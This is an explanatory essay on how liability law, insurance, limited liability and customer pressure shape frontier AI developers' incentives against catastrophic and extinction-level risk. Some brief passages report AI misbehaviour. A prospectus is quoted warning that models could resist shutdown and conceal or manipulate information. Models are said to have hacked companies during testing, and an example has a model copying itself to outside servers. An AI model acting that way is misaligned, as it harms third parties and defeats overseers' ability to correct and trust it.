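# How catastrophic risk affects insurance, liability and company incentives in AI development

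## The losses at stake and who would pay for them

Companies that build artificial intelligence can owe money to the people their systems harm, and in most industries that prospect gives a company some reason to be careful. AI is unusual in the scale of harm that its own developers describe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, according to CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The worry is also common outside the companies. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts, whose median respondent put the chance of an AI-caused extinction-level event at 5 percent. Whether such risks affect the finances of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose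 models) or their insurers depends heavily on the size of the loss.

One small loss involved a chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot wrongly suggested that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate and awarded Moffatt C$650.88, according to CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*.

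Cyberattacks in which criminals use AI are expensive, but the losses have rarely been ruinous so far. Nairametrics' *AI cyberattacks surge 56%, cost businesses $6.04 million per breach* (2026) reports that IBM put the average at $6.04 million per breach in 2026, against $5.03 million for malicious attacks without AI, and that the FBI recorded a little over $893 million of losses from AI-linked cybercrime in all of 2025. The closest comparison for a single AI-assisted attack costing billions is the theft of $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, in October 2026. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and Yeni Şafak's *Binance covers 95% of $6.3B North Korean crypto hack* reports no clear evidence that the thieves used AI. The theft still shows how much one successful break-in at a rich target can cost, with or without AI.

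An event that kills everyone has no such price, because nobody survives to bring a claim or to pay one.

### Why paying for harm should make a firm careful

Liability is the legal duty to compensate those one has harmed. Under strict liability, a firm must pay for any harm it causes, while under negligence, the kind of rule that made Air Canada liable, it must pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Economists treat liability mainly as a price on risky conduct. They define care as whatever a firm spends or gives up to make harm less likely or less severe, which for an AI developer includes delaying a model's release to test it longer.

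Suppose a planned release has a 1-in-100 chance of doing $1 billion of harm to outsiders, an expected harm of $10 million. Another month of testing would cost $4 million and halve the chance. A firm liable for the whole billion would do the testing, because it would cut expected damages by $5 million. A second month would also cost $4 million but would lower the chance only from 1 in 200 to 1 in 300, saving about $1.7 million, so the firm would release the model after the first. Someone counting everyone's costs, including the victims', would stop at the same point, because full liability makes the firm bear the whole cost of the harm. Economists call this the right amount of care, even though some accidents will still happen, because preventing them would cost more than the expected harm it would avoid.

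For this to work, the firm has to know the odds at least roughly, victims have to trace the harm and prove it, and courts have to value it correctly. The firm also has to be able to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models what happens when it cannot. A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages a court finds it liable for, and Shavell notes that firms as well as individuals can be judgment-proof, even after counting their insurance. In the example above, the first month of testing saves a firm with only $500 million in assets at most $2.5 million, so the firm skips it.

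Under limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If damages use up the company's assets, a court cannot take shareholders' homes to cover the rest.

Liability insurance increases how much a firm can pay for harm to others, because the insurer, in return for a premium, covers what the firm owes up to a limit. But it also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that requiring firms to insure tends to improve their incentives to take care if insurers can observe that care and charge careless firms more, but weakens those incentives if insurers cannot observe it. Friedman points out that a judgment-proof firm, one that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause, has a moral hazard problem even without insurance. The public already bears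 the risk of losses beyond what the firm can pay, and receives no premium for doing so.

### Five sizes of loss

It is more useful to sort losses by who could pay for them than by the number of dollars. The Indian exchange WazirX lost about $234 million to hackers in 2024, nearly half its assets, and had to restructure, according to Yeni Şafak. Binance lost about 27 times as much and stayed in business. For a frontier developer the sizes run roughly like this:

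1. Payable from revenue. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports, which is about $90 million a day. IBM's average AI-driven breach would cost it less than two hours of sales.
2. Payable from insurance. The loss is too large or too sudden to treat as a running cost, but it fits under the policy's limit. OpenAI had cover of perhaps $300 million for emerging AI risks in late 2025, though the reported figures conflict, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025).
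3. Payable only from the firm's whole worth. The company must sell assets, find new investors or close. Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage, a figure Friedman uses as a yardstick, and a loss of that order would fall here for a developer whose shares are worth a trillion dollars.
4. Beyond the firm but within reach of governments. Friedman's other yardstick is the coronavirus pandemic, at an estimated $16 trillion for the United States alone. No company could pay that. A state can at least tax, borrow and organise relief, even if it never makes everyone whole.
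5. Extinction.

In practice the first three overlap. Revenue is not spare money, as Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same half-year. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) notes that the lawsuits have arrived before the industry is profitable, so developers try to meet them from insurance and from money that investors put in for other purposes. Anthropic was reportedly using some of its own funds for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Insurance also looks very small relative to revenue for the largest companies. If Anthropic's cover resembles what OpenAI reportedly had, it equals three or four days of sales, and could add very little between the losses Anthropic can pay from revenue and those it can pay only from the firm's whole worth. Insurance would make a bigger difference to a small AI company with modest sales and a decent policy.

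A company's market value reflects the profits that investors expect, not the cash it holds. An accident bad enough to produce a $100 billion claim would probably lower those expectations, and therefore the market value, on the same day.

### What California and New York count as catastrophic

Two American states have put a threshold into law. California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, also requires that the model do at least one of the following:

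- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

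New York's original RAISE Act set a different threshold from California's. It defined "critical harm" as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured or at least $1 billion in damages, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopts California's thresholds and the same three kinds of conduct. A fall in share value does not count as lost property.

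This definition would cover a $6.3 billion theft by a model acting alone, but probably not the same theft by a gang using the model as a tool, because people would have directed the attack.

The thresholds are also low relative to the size of the companies they govern. A billion dollars is about eleven days of Anthropic's sales. The statutory meaning of "catastrophic" therefore ranges from a loss that a frontier developer could cover with two weeks of sales to human extinction, and many disputes about catastrophe and incentives are between people thinking of opposite ends of that range. It is clearer to reserve "catastrophic loss" for events above roughly these thresholds that humanity survives, and to use "extinction-level risk" for events that it would not survive.

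Neither threshold sets what a developer must pay for the harm it causes. New York's attorney general can seek at most $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to report an incident or to follow the company's own published safety framework. Victims get no new right to sue, but they keep any claims they have under ordinary liability law.

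### Who pays, and in what order

Victims usually claim against the company, but its insurer may well pay first. UA.News' *Hackers steal $6.3 billion from Binance*, citing Reuters, describes the usual order of payment: insurance up to the policy's limit, less any deductible and subject to its exclusions, then the company's own capital and reserves. An exclusion is a clause that removes a named kind of loss from cover. Many older policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, and lawyers call the resulting protection "silent" cover, a term explained in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

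Insurers also have a limited collective capacity, the total they are willing and able to put at risk on one kind of loss. Correlated losses, which strike many policyholders at once because they share a cause, use it up quickly. In one Bloomberg Law scenario, an AI-enabled attack causes such losses by spreading through a shared vendor. Anthropic concedes in its IPO filing that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity for a catastrophic AI incident, and that the company could face "potentially significant uninsured losses" (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*).

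The company's own assets are the next source of payment. Binance drew on an emergency fund of about $1 billion, part of a fund attached to its futures business and its corporate treasury, according to Hindustan Times' *Binance says it has covered 90% of losses* (2026). UA.News' *Binance co-CEO apologizes for $6.3 billion hack* reports that Binance later said it had compensated its customers in full, with the emergency fund still at half its target. Lieber and Bernard (2026), in *What protections exist for Binance's customers?*, think Binance had no real choice because customers who lost confidence would leave, although apparently no American authority could have forced it to pay. An AI developer would not face that pressure from people who were injured by its model but had never dealt with the company.

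If a company's assets can't cover what it owes, it becomes insolvent, and lenders holding collateral are paid before accident victims. Suppliers with unpaid contracts would have claims on the same remaining money as the victims. Hindustan Times lists Anthropic's commitments as at least $110 billion to Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion under arrangements with SpaceXAI.

Victims can also seek compensation from other defendants, such as the business that used the model. The British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable. In 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla only partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software but still awarded more than $240 million, according to EconoFact. New York's law preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else is to blame. Friedman proposes that when a catastrophe costs more than one frontier developer can pay, the other frontier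 developers should cover the excess in proportion to how risky each of them is. For now, they owe nothing merely for being in the same industry.

The state might pay next. The United States guarantees bank deposits, but Lieber and Bernard find no such guarantee for cryptocurrency customers and call a bailout uncertain. Help after an AI disaster would likewise depend heavily on what politicians decided at the time. Victims bear any losses that nobody else covers, and in an extinction they would bear the entire loss.

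### The views and the questions between them

One view is that extinction-level risk puts almost no financial pressure on developers or insurers, because a company can lose only what it has and nobody would be left to collect it. A more hopeful view is that self-interest already restrains developers, because unsafe products drive away customers and damage reputations. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in its prospectus, claiming that "the market will reward" reliable and secure systems, as quoted in the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic lists 'existential risks to humanity' as one of its risk factors*. Some lawyers want courts to use punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, to charge developers for the risk of catastrophes that could never be compensated, when a smaller accident or a near miss shows that one could have happened. Advocates of compulsory insurance expect premiums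 to put a price on the risk before any disaster. Some critics of relying on liability want safety rules set in advance, while others want limits on what developers can owe.

These people disagree somewhat about values, but also about four questions of fact. Can insurers price losses of a kind that has hardly ever occurred? Do investors value a developer less because of the chance of catastrophe? Does commercial competition outweigh any caution the other pressures produce? And how do a developer's incentives change as the possible loss grows from a few days' revenue to more than the company is worth, and then to extinction?

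## The view that extinction risk puts almost no financial pressure on firms or insurers

People who hold this view usually start from the fact that no firm can pay more in damages than it has. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills one million people. The damages would bankrupt the company that created it and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no financial reason to care whether the toll might be two million instead. Extinction is the most extreme case, because no court would remain to award damages at all. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem".

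### What the firm stands to lose

Shavell worked out the mathematics in 1986, for accidents of any kind. Let x be what a firm spends on care and p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, though each extra dollar buys less safety than the one before. Let h be the harm an accident would do, and A the most the firm can pay. Someone counting everyone's costs would choose the x that makes this total as small as possible:

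x + p(x)·h

A firm that must pay for the harm it does, but cannot pay more than A, minimises a different total:

x + p(x)·min(h, A)

Here min(h, A) is the smaller of the harm and what the firm can pay. While h is below A, the totals are the same and the firm takes the right amount of care. Once h exceeds A, further harm adds nothing to the firm's incentive, so a firm that can pay $1 trillion has the same financial reason to avoid a $2 trillion disaster as to avoid extinction.

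In an example with purely illustrative numbers, a developer worth $1.3 trillion runs a 0.2% chance each year of killing everyone, and could cut one year's risk to 0.1% for $2 billion. Extinction would wipe out the firm's value, so the precaution saves the firm $1.3 billion in expected value. That is less than the precaution costs, so the firm declines it. If eight billion lives are valued at $1 million each, ignoring everyone who might be born later, the harm from extinction is $8 quadrillion. The same precaution is then worth $8 trillion to society, or 4,000 times its cost.

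The firm still has a weak incentive to take the precaution. This developer would pay up to $1.3 billion for it, and a richer one would pay more. Anthropic's planned share sale would value the company at about $2 trillion, according to an October 2026 opinion article on the news site Common Dreams. A developer worth that much would roughly break even on the precaution. A start-up worth $10 billion would pay at most $10 million for it, even if its model were equally dangerous. Shavell proves that under strict liability a party with few enough assets takes no care.

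He also separates how carefully a firm acts from whether it should undertake the activity at all. In his example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility can lose no more than its $100 million. If the illustrative developer skips the precaution, its own expected loss from extinction is $2.6 billion a year. It will therefore go ahead with any project that earns more than that, although the expected loss to everyone is $16 trillion.

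The formula also gives the firm no reason to make a disaster smaller unless the firm could then avoid bankruptcy. A safeguard that turned an extinction into a $2 trillion catastrophe would save nearly everyone, but it would have no financial value to a firm that either event would bankrupt.

For survivable accidents, negligence can work better than strict liability. Shavell shows that it gives a firm with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care, because a firm that takes due care owes nothing, whereas under strict liability care only reduces the chance of owing damages. Suppose the developer faced a 0.2% chance of a survivable disaster large enough to bankrupt it, and courts regarded the $2 billion precaution as due care. Spending $2 billion would remove an expected liability of $2.6 billion, so the developer would take the precaution. But extinction would destroy careful firms along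 with careless ones, so the precaution would save the developer only $1.3 billion under either rule.

The possibility of bankruptcy can also encourage care. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, discusses the economist T. Randolph Beard's point that a firm that may go bankrupt gets a discount on precautions, because it pays for them partly with money it would otherwise lose to its victims. The discount roughly equals the chance of the accident, so a 0.1% risk takes only about $2 million off the $2 billion price of the precautions. Trout agrees with Shavell that the effect matters less for rarer accidents, so it does little to encourage precautions against unlikely catastrophes.

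### Why insurers and governments do not fill the gap

A firm that could never pay for all the harm it might do has little reason to insure against it. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might owe $100,000. For this person, 70% of the premium for full cover would go towards the $70,000 they would never have paid without insurance. In his model, someone in this position who cares only about the average outcome buys no cover, and even someone who dislikes risk buys none if their assets are low enough.

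For losses that humanity survives, a government can require firms to buy insurance, which gives insurers a financial stake in how careful those firms are. Weil (2026) argues in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that compulsory liability insurance for AI would make insurers risk their own capital on their assessments of risk.

A fair premium is the chance of a claim multiplied by the payment. After extinction nobody can make or pay a claim, so the fair premium for extinction risk is zero. An insurer could offer a developer unlimited cover against human extinction for free and expect to lose nothing by it. The insurer would lose all its capital if everyone died, but that would happen with or without the policy.

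An insurer influences a developer's care mainly by charging less when the developer is safer. Suppose a developer holds a $10 billion policy against catastrophic losses short of extinction, with a 1% chance each year of a full claim. The fair annual premium is $100 million. If a precaution halved the chance of a claim, the premium should fall to $50 million, and the insurer would have good reason to check that the developer had taken it. But a precaution that halved only the chance of extinction would leave the premium at $100 million. An insurer that hired engineers to check for it would raise its own costs without avoiding any claims, and a competitor that skipped the checks could undercut it. Neither a legal requirement to insure nor perfect information about the developer's conduct would change that. Insurers might still reduce extinction risk indirectly, by requiring precautions against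 smaller losses that also make extinction less likely.

Governments often take on risks that private insurers will not. Trout's examples are American federal support for terrorism insurance and nuclear power operators. Governments also have a selfish reason to get involved. They cannot credibly promise to leave disaster victims without relief, so they will end up paying for part of a disaster anyway and are better off collecting contributions from the industry beforehand. Trout notes that this reason does not apply to existential risks, because governments are also judgment-proof against those and would owe nothing afterward.

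Politicians and voters still have every other reason to prevent extinction, but those reasons affect a developer's finances only if the state imposes a cost in advance, such as the compulsory fee based on estimated risk that Trout proposes. Most of the remedies Shavell suggests for judgment-proof firms, such as minimum assets or liability for parent companies, depend on someone collecting money after the accident. Safety regulation does not depend on this, and neither do criminal penalties if prosecutors can act on dangerous conduct before it causes harm.

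### Limited liability as a subsidy to risk

Some of the shortfall between h and A is unavoidable because the money to cover it does not exist. Some is due to limited liability, a legal choice that lets shareholders keep their other wealth while victims go unpaid.

Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, argue that limited liability leads companies to spend too little on precautions. They argue that it also draws too much investment into hazardous industries, because a company can be worth owning even when it does more harm than good. They describe small firms that could not survive without limited liability as "effectively being subsidized by their tort victims". The Common Dreams article applies similar reasoning to frontier developers. It argues that limited liability is a privilege the state grants on the premise that someone will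 insure, regulate or otherwise compensate for the harm a firm does, and that no one could compensate for an existential catastrophe.

Debt makes the subsidy larger. If lenders had supplied $500 billion of the illustrative developer's $1.3 trillion, its shareholders would have only $800 billion at stake, and the $2 billion precaution would be worth $800 million to them.

There is some evidence that firms respond to the subsidy. Hansmann and Kraakman cite research by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, who found that the number of small firms grew unusually fast in hazardous American industries between 1967 and 1980, apparently because companies wanted to separate dangerous work from valuable assets. Ringleb and Wiggins did not report how many of these firms were subsidiaries of larger ones. Trout cites the same research and a later study of oil and gas drilling as strong evidence that judgment-proof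 firms take more risk.

Large companies have gone bankrupt over injury claims much less often. Hansmann and Kraakman accept this, but point to eleven major asbestos companies that had failed since the start of 1982. One of them, Johns-Manville, put $1.7 billion, most of its value, into a trust for victims. The trust ran out of money after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims, which left claims worth an estimated $6 billion. This evidence supports Shavell's model in general, but all of it concerns losses that society survived, and no industry's record can test the extinction case directly.

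Hansmann and Kraakman would make shareholders pay whatever damages the company cannot, in proportion to their holdings. If a hotel fire did $200 million more damage than the hotel company could pay for, an investor with 5% of the shares would owe $10 million. They think even a catastrophic judgment is unlikely to exceed a listed company's value by more than about five times. At that limit, the illustrative developer's shareholders would owe $6.5 trillion on top of the company's own $1.3 trillion. Cutting the chance of such a disaster by a tenth of a percentage point would save them an expected $7.8 billion, far more than the $2 billion cost of the precaution.

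Unlimited liability would make no direct difference in an extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. Hansmann and Kraakman acknowledge that even for survivable losses, it "merely pushes back the limits on liability" to the point where shareholders themselves go bankrupt. They imagine a small investor with 5% of a $100,000 portfolio in a company that causes a catastrophe, who might have to pay $25,000 under their rule. In an extinction, she would lose the whole $100,000 and everything else she owned, with or without limited liability.

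That is a problem for the illustration, which counts only the developer's value. If the developer's shares made up 5% of its owners' total wealth, extinction would cost them $26 trillion, and the precaution would save them an expected $26 billion. A board that looked after its shareholders' total wealth would readily pay the $2 billion. But boards mostly look after the value of one company, and even $26 trillion is only about 1/300 of the harm.

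### Three assumptions that could fail

So far the argument has assumed that owners count only money, that the firm knows the risk, and that no smaller loss comes first.

Unlike the owners in the illustration, real owners presumably value their own lives, and fear of dying may restrain them more than any lawsuit. Friedman quotes remarks by Elon Musk, the chief executive of xAI, which suggest that such motives are real but may not last. Musk said he had been "dragging my feet" on AI and humanoid robots because he did not want to make the Terminator real. He then decided that it was happening with or without him, and that he would rather take part.

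In terms of the formula, Musk had come to think that his own restraint did almost nothing to lower p(x). Someone who greatly fears extinction can still think that. A few remarks are weak evidence in any case. Better evidence would be what developers give up when no regulator or customer demands it, such as the revenue from a model they choose not to release.

Nobody has the figures that the firm in the illustration has, which are a yearly risk of 0.2% and a cost of $2 billion to halve it. In the 2023 survey that put the median estimate of an AI-caused extinction-level event at 5%, a tenth of respondents said 25% or more. Friedman also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the risk between 10% and 25%, and that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton puts it above 50%. None of these estimates covers how much one company could reduce the risk by spending a given amount, which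 the company would need to know.

A firm's decision depends heavily on its estimate of the risk. A developer that believed its work carried a 10% chance of extinction, and that $2 billion would halve that chance, would value the precaution at $65 billion and buy it on financial grounds alone. If it put the risk at 0.01%, halving it would be worth $65 million, and the developer would not spend the $2 billion. So the claim that extinction risk puts almost no pressure on firms holds best when the risk is small, or when the people in charge think it is. At high estimates, the firm has a strong financial reason to take some care, though still far less care than the harm would justify.

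There is some reason to expect AI companies' own estimates of extinction risk to be low. Trout thinks overconfidence is common in a young industry with many venture-backed start-ups, and the developers least worried about the danger are the least likely to hold back. Share prices and insurers' quotes may show whether anyone outside the companies is acting on a different estimate.

The assumption that no smaller loss comes first may be the most important of the three. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in scenarios where nobody could pay compensation. But if a fault that might cause extinction is likely to cause an ordinary accident first, the developer has a financial reason to fix it early. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic tells investors in its draft prospectus that its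 models could "resist shutdown" and "conceal or manipulate information". A model that did either in a customer's systems could do expensive damage long before anything worse happened, and the customer could sue.

Weil would have courts add punitive damages in such cases to reflect the larger danger, but he acknowledges that this can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. In a post for LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, he likewise writes that liability can do little about a risk that is unlikely to produce warning shots. Developers' expectations matter as much as actual events, because a developer that doesn't foresee an early accident won't spend money to avoid one.

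Developers could also learn the wrong lesson from early accidents. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that heavy damages might lead companies to eliminate the warning shots without doing much about the catastrophic risk. For example, a developer could train a model not to misbehave where customers would notice and sue, without fixing the underlying fault. Records of AI accidents can help settle how serious this problem is, if investigators can tell whether a small failure and a feared large one share a cause, and whether the developer's repair dealt with that cause. If a model caused no trouble until it caused an extinction, there would be no such record, and no earlier claim for a court or an insurer to act on.

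## The view that self-interest, customers and reputation already restrain developers

A careless AI developer can lose a great deal even if nobody sues it. Its customers can leave, its shares can become worthless, and in the worst case its owners and staff can die along with everyone else. People who believe these risks already keep developers careful do not see safety as depending on courts or insurers working well, so they worry less that nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

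Anthropic makes this case most openly, claiming in its prospectus that the market will reward reliable and secure systems. Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes Amodei, one of the company's founders, as saying, "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" Kahn (2025) reported that the company's emphasis on safety was helping it win over big business, in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*.

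Economic research also supports this argument. Trout describes work by Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, the economist behind the judgment-proof model, who argue that market forces can partly or even wholly replace liability in making products safe. A customer who expects a product to do $100 of harm will pay $100 less for it, so a manufacturer that can remove the danger for $60 gains by doing so.

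A company selling shares has a reason to tell investors that safety is profitable, so Anthropic's statements are weak evidence on their own. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, suspects that the company also played down in its prospectus how much it would give up for safety, in order to sound like a normal business.

### Owners and staff would die too

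Suppose a developer has 5,000 insiders, counting founders, staff and major shareholders, and each values their own life at $10 million. Economists infer such figures from what people will pay to avoid small risks, so someone who would pay $10,000 to escape a 1-in-1,000 chance of death values their life at $10 million. Together the insiders' lives add $50 billion to what extinction would cost the firm and the people in it.

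That amount is small compared with the market value of a leading developer, and only 2.5% of the $2 trillion valuation that Anthropic sought. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that the company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and closed 17% above the offer price. If Anthropic reached the valuation it sought at the offer price, the first day's rise was worth about $340 billion.

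The illustrative developer, worth $1.3 trillion, declines a $2 billion precaution that would cut the yearly chance of extinction from 0.2% to 0.1%, because the precaution is worth only $1.3 billion to it. Counting the insiders' lives raises that value to $1.35 billion, which is still too little. The average insider would have to value survival at $140 million for the precaution to be worth its cost.

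But the founders who make the decision are much richer than the average insider. A founder with a $10 billion fortune might well pay $100 million, 1% of it, to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, which implies a life valued at $100 billion. Seven such founders would be enough to justify the precaution. They may also have the power to insist on it, since Anthropic's founders hold a special share that Mowshowitz expects will let them largely run the company indefinitely. This argument is much better than the one based on 5,000 ordinary lives.

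The argument from self-interest fails if founders doubt the danger. A founder who thinks a precaution would lower the chance of extinction by only 1 in 10 million might pay just $10,000 for it, even if he values his life highly.

People who believe in the danger don't necessarily slow down. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, even though he puts the danger at 10% to 25%. According to Mint, Anthropic's founders told prospective shareholders that they started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits "and avoid its dangers". Trout thinks industry leaders generally believe that whoever builds human-level AI first will decide the fate of humanity. For someone who believes that, fear of extinction is also a reason to build it before a less careful rival does.

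Even if every developer sincerely wants to live, one developer's mistake might be enough to kill everyone. Trout applies the unilateralist's curse, the idea that the more people there are who can each take a dangerous step alone, the more likely it is that one of them will wrongly judge it safe, even if they all mean well. If each of ten developers had an independent 5% chance of making that mistake about a lethal system, the chance that at least one would make it is about 40%.

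Fear of their own deaths gives insiders almost no incentive to prevent disasters that humanity would survive. If an AI-designed virus killed a million of the world's eight billion people at random, the expected number of deaths among the 5,000 insiders would be less than one, a loss they would value at about $6 million.

### Losing the company's future

A disaster far short of extinction could still put a company out of business. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which the owners of a bankrupt firm lose its future profits as well as its current assets. Evans and Gilpatric call the firm's resulting incentive to stay in business a survival motive. The illustrative developer's $1.3 trillion market value already includes those expected profits, so the survival motive adds nothing to that figure. But the motive does give companies a reason to avoid accidents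 for which they would owe little. If customers left after a disaster that nobody could prove the developer had caused, the owners would still lose those profits.

A firm in this model can fail because of an accident or because it runs out of money, and spending on care makes an accident less likely but running out of money more likely. For example, a start-up might have a 2% yearly chance of a ruinous accident and a 20% chance of running out of cash. A safety programme would halve the 2%, but its cost and the delay would raise the 20% to 23%. The start-up's chance of surviving the year would fall from about 78% to 76%, so if it cared only about survival, it would not adopt the programme. If it had plenty of cash, it would. Evans and Gilpatric find that firms whose main fear is liability can take more care than would be best for society. Trout also cites studies, including one of airlines,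 which found that firms in financial difficulty had less safe products or more workplace injuries.

Trout wrote in late 2025 that many AI start-ups had more to fear from falling behind than from a rare and uncertain lawsuit. Anthropic now looks much less short of money. Mowshowitz attributes its net loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026 to a rise in the value of its own shares, which forced it to revalue some of its debt. It had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the period and $131 billion on hand. But it has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, and according to Mowshowitz, it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its models learn to improve their successors. A developer in that position can easily afford more safety researchers but would find it much harder to accept a year's delay.

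Managers may also look less far ahead than owners do. Trout quotes the scholar John Downer, who argues that people who hold their posts for only a few years are poorly placed to prevent very rare accidents. If the yearly risk of an accident is 0.2%, a chief executive who stays five years has a 99% chance of leaving before one happens. Founders who expect to stay for decades have more reason to worry, which is another argument for founder control.

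### What business customers pay for

Customers press developers to make their models reliable. Trout thinks chatbots' tendency to invent facts slows their use in high-stakes work such as core banking. A developer that solved the problem would win that business, so developers have a reason to work on it without being ordered to. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren, of the investment research firm Sage Road Research, argues that misbehaving models affect "whether or not they can scale". Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue of almost $4.6 billion in 2025, and neither had a long-term contract. Losing one of them would have cost Anthropic roughly half a billion dollars a year.

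The threat to leave matters because customers often cannot recover much in damages. Contracts for business software commonly cap what the supplier owes, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Under such a cap, a company that pays an AI developer $2 million a year can recover at most $2 million if a coding agent wrecks its systems and causes a $200 million loss. The company bears the rest unless its own insurer covers the failure. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, and Trout notes that Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe have promised to defend business customers against copyright claims.

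A third party injured by the model never agreed to the cap, so they can still sue the developer for the full loss. If they sue the customer instead, the customer may have to pay the full loss and recover only $2 million from the developer.

Some customers want fewer restrictions. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic expects possible "significant reputational harm" from the dispute, and warns that other customers might delay purchases or demand more protection in their contracts. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei said that Anthropic is under enormous commercial pressure and that its safety work makes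 things "even harder for ourselves", which suggests that customers do not fully pay for that work.

### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Trout's explanation for this mixed picture is that markets punish some accidents much more than others. He separates product accidents, which harm the developer's own customers, from non-product accidents, which harm people who never dealt with it. He also separates small, frequent accidents from rare ones that cost more than $100 million, and calls the latter catastrophic, although $100 million is only a tenth of California's threshold for property damage. His examples for AI are roughly these:

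| | Harm to customers | Harm to strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows a model's bad advice and suffers a minor injury | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted work |
| Rare, above $100 million | A coding agent puts a bug into a core technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model under test copies itself to outside servers and commits major cybercrimes |

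Customers can judge the risk of bad advice from an AI system fairly well, because it happens often and reviewers publish error rates. They care just as much about a bug that could shut down their business, but they have far less information about that risk. Trout points out that even business customers struggle to foresee what a widely deployed AI system might do. In the economic models he reviews, the less customers know about a product's safety, the further the developer's level of care tends to fall below the right level.

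Customers have little reason to pay for safety when the victims would be strangers. A precaution that removed a 1-in-10,000 chance of $10 billion in harm to strangers would be worth $1 million to society, but it would not raise the price customers would pay for the model. However, a business that deploys a model can be liable to the people it serves, as Air Canada was to its passenger, so it will want a model that doesn't harm them. This incentive doesn't apply to a model that escapes during testing, because no customer would be liable for the harm.

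Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 are a rough test of this view. By the end of September, according to the Los Angeles Times, safety concerns had grown after AI models hacked companies, created fake identities and broke into government websites during testing. Anthropic's revenue still rose 45% over three months, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz considers that growth disappointing and attributes it to a rough patch in the quality of Anthropic's models, a problem with data retention, an impressive rival model from OpenAI and perhaps the season. He does not list harm to strangers as a cause. This is only one commentator's account of one quarter, but by that account customers reacted to problems that affected them.

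Trout also sees signs of neglect in a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% of whom wanted society to give safety research more priority. Fewer respondents chose "much more" when the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions, and Trout infers from this that catastrophic risks are more neglected. This evidence is fairly weak because the survey measured opinions, not company spending. Trout also works for an AI insurer, and the finding supports the compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks that he favours. His point about strangers holds up better because it doesn't rely on the survey.

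### Three Mile Island and the industry's shared reputation

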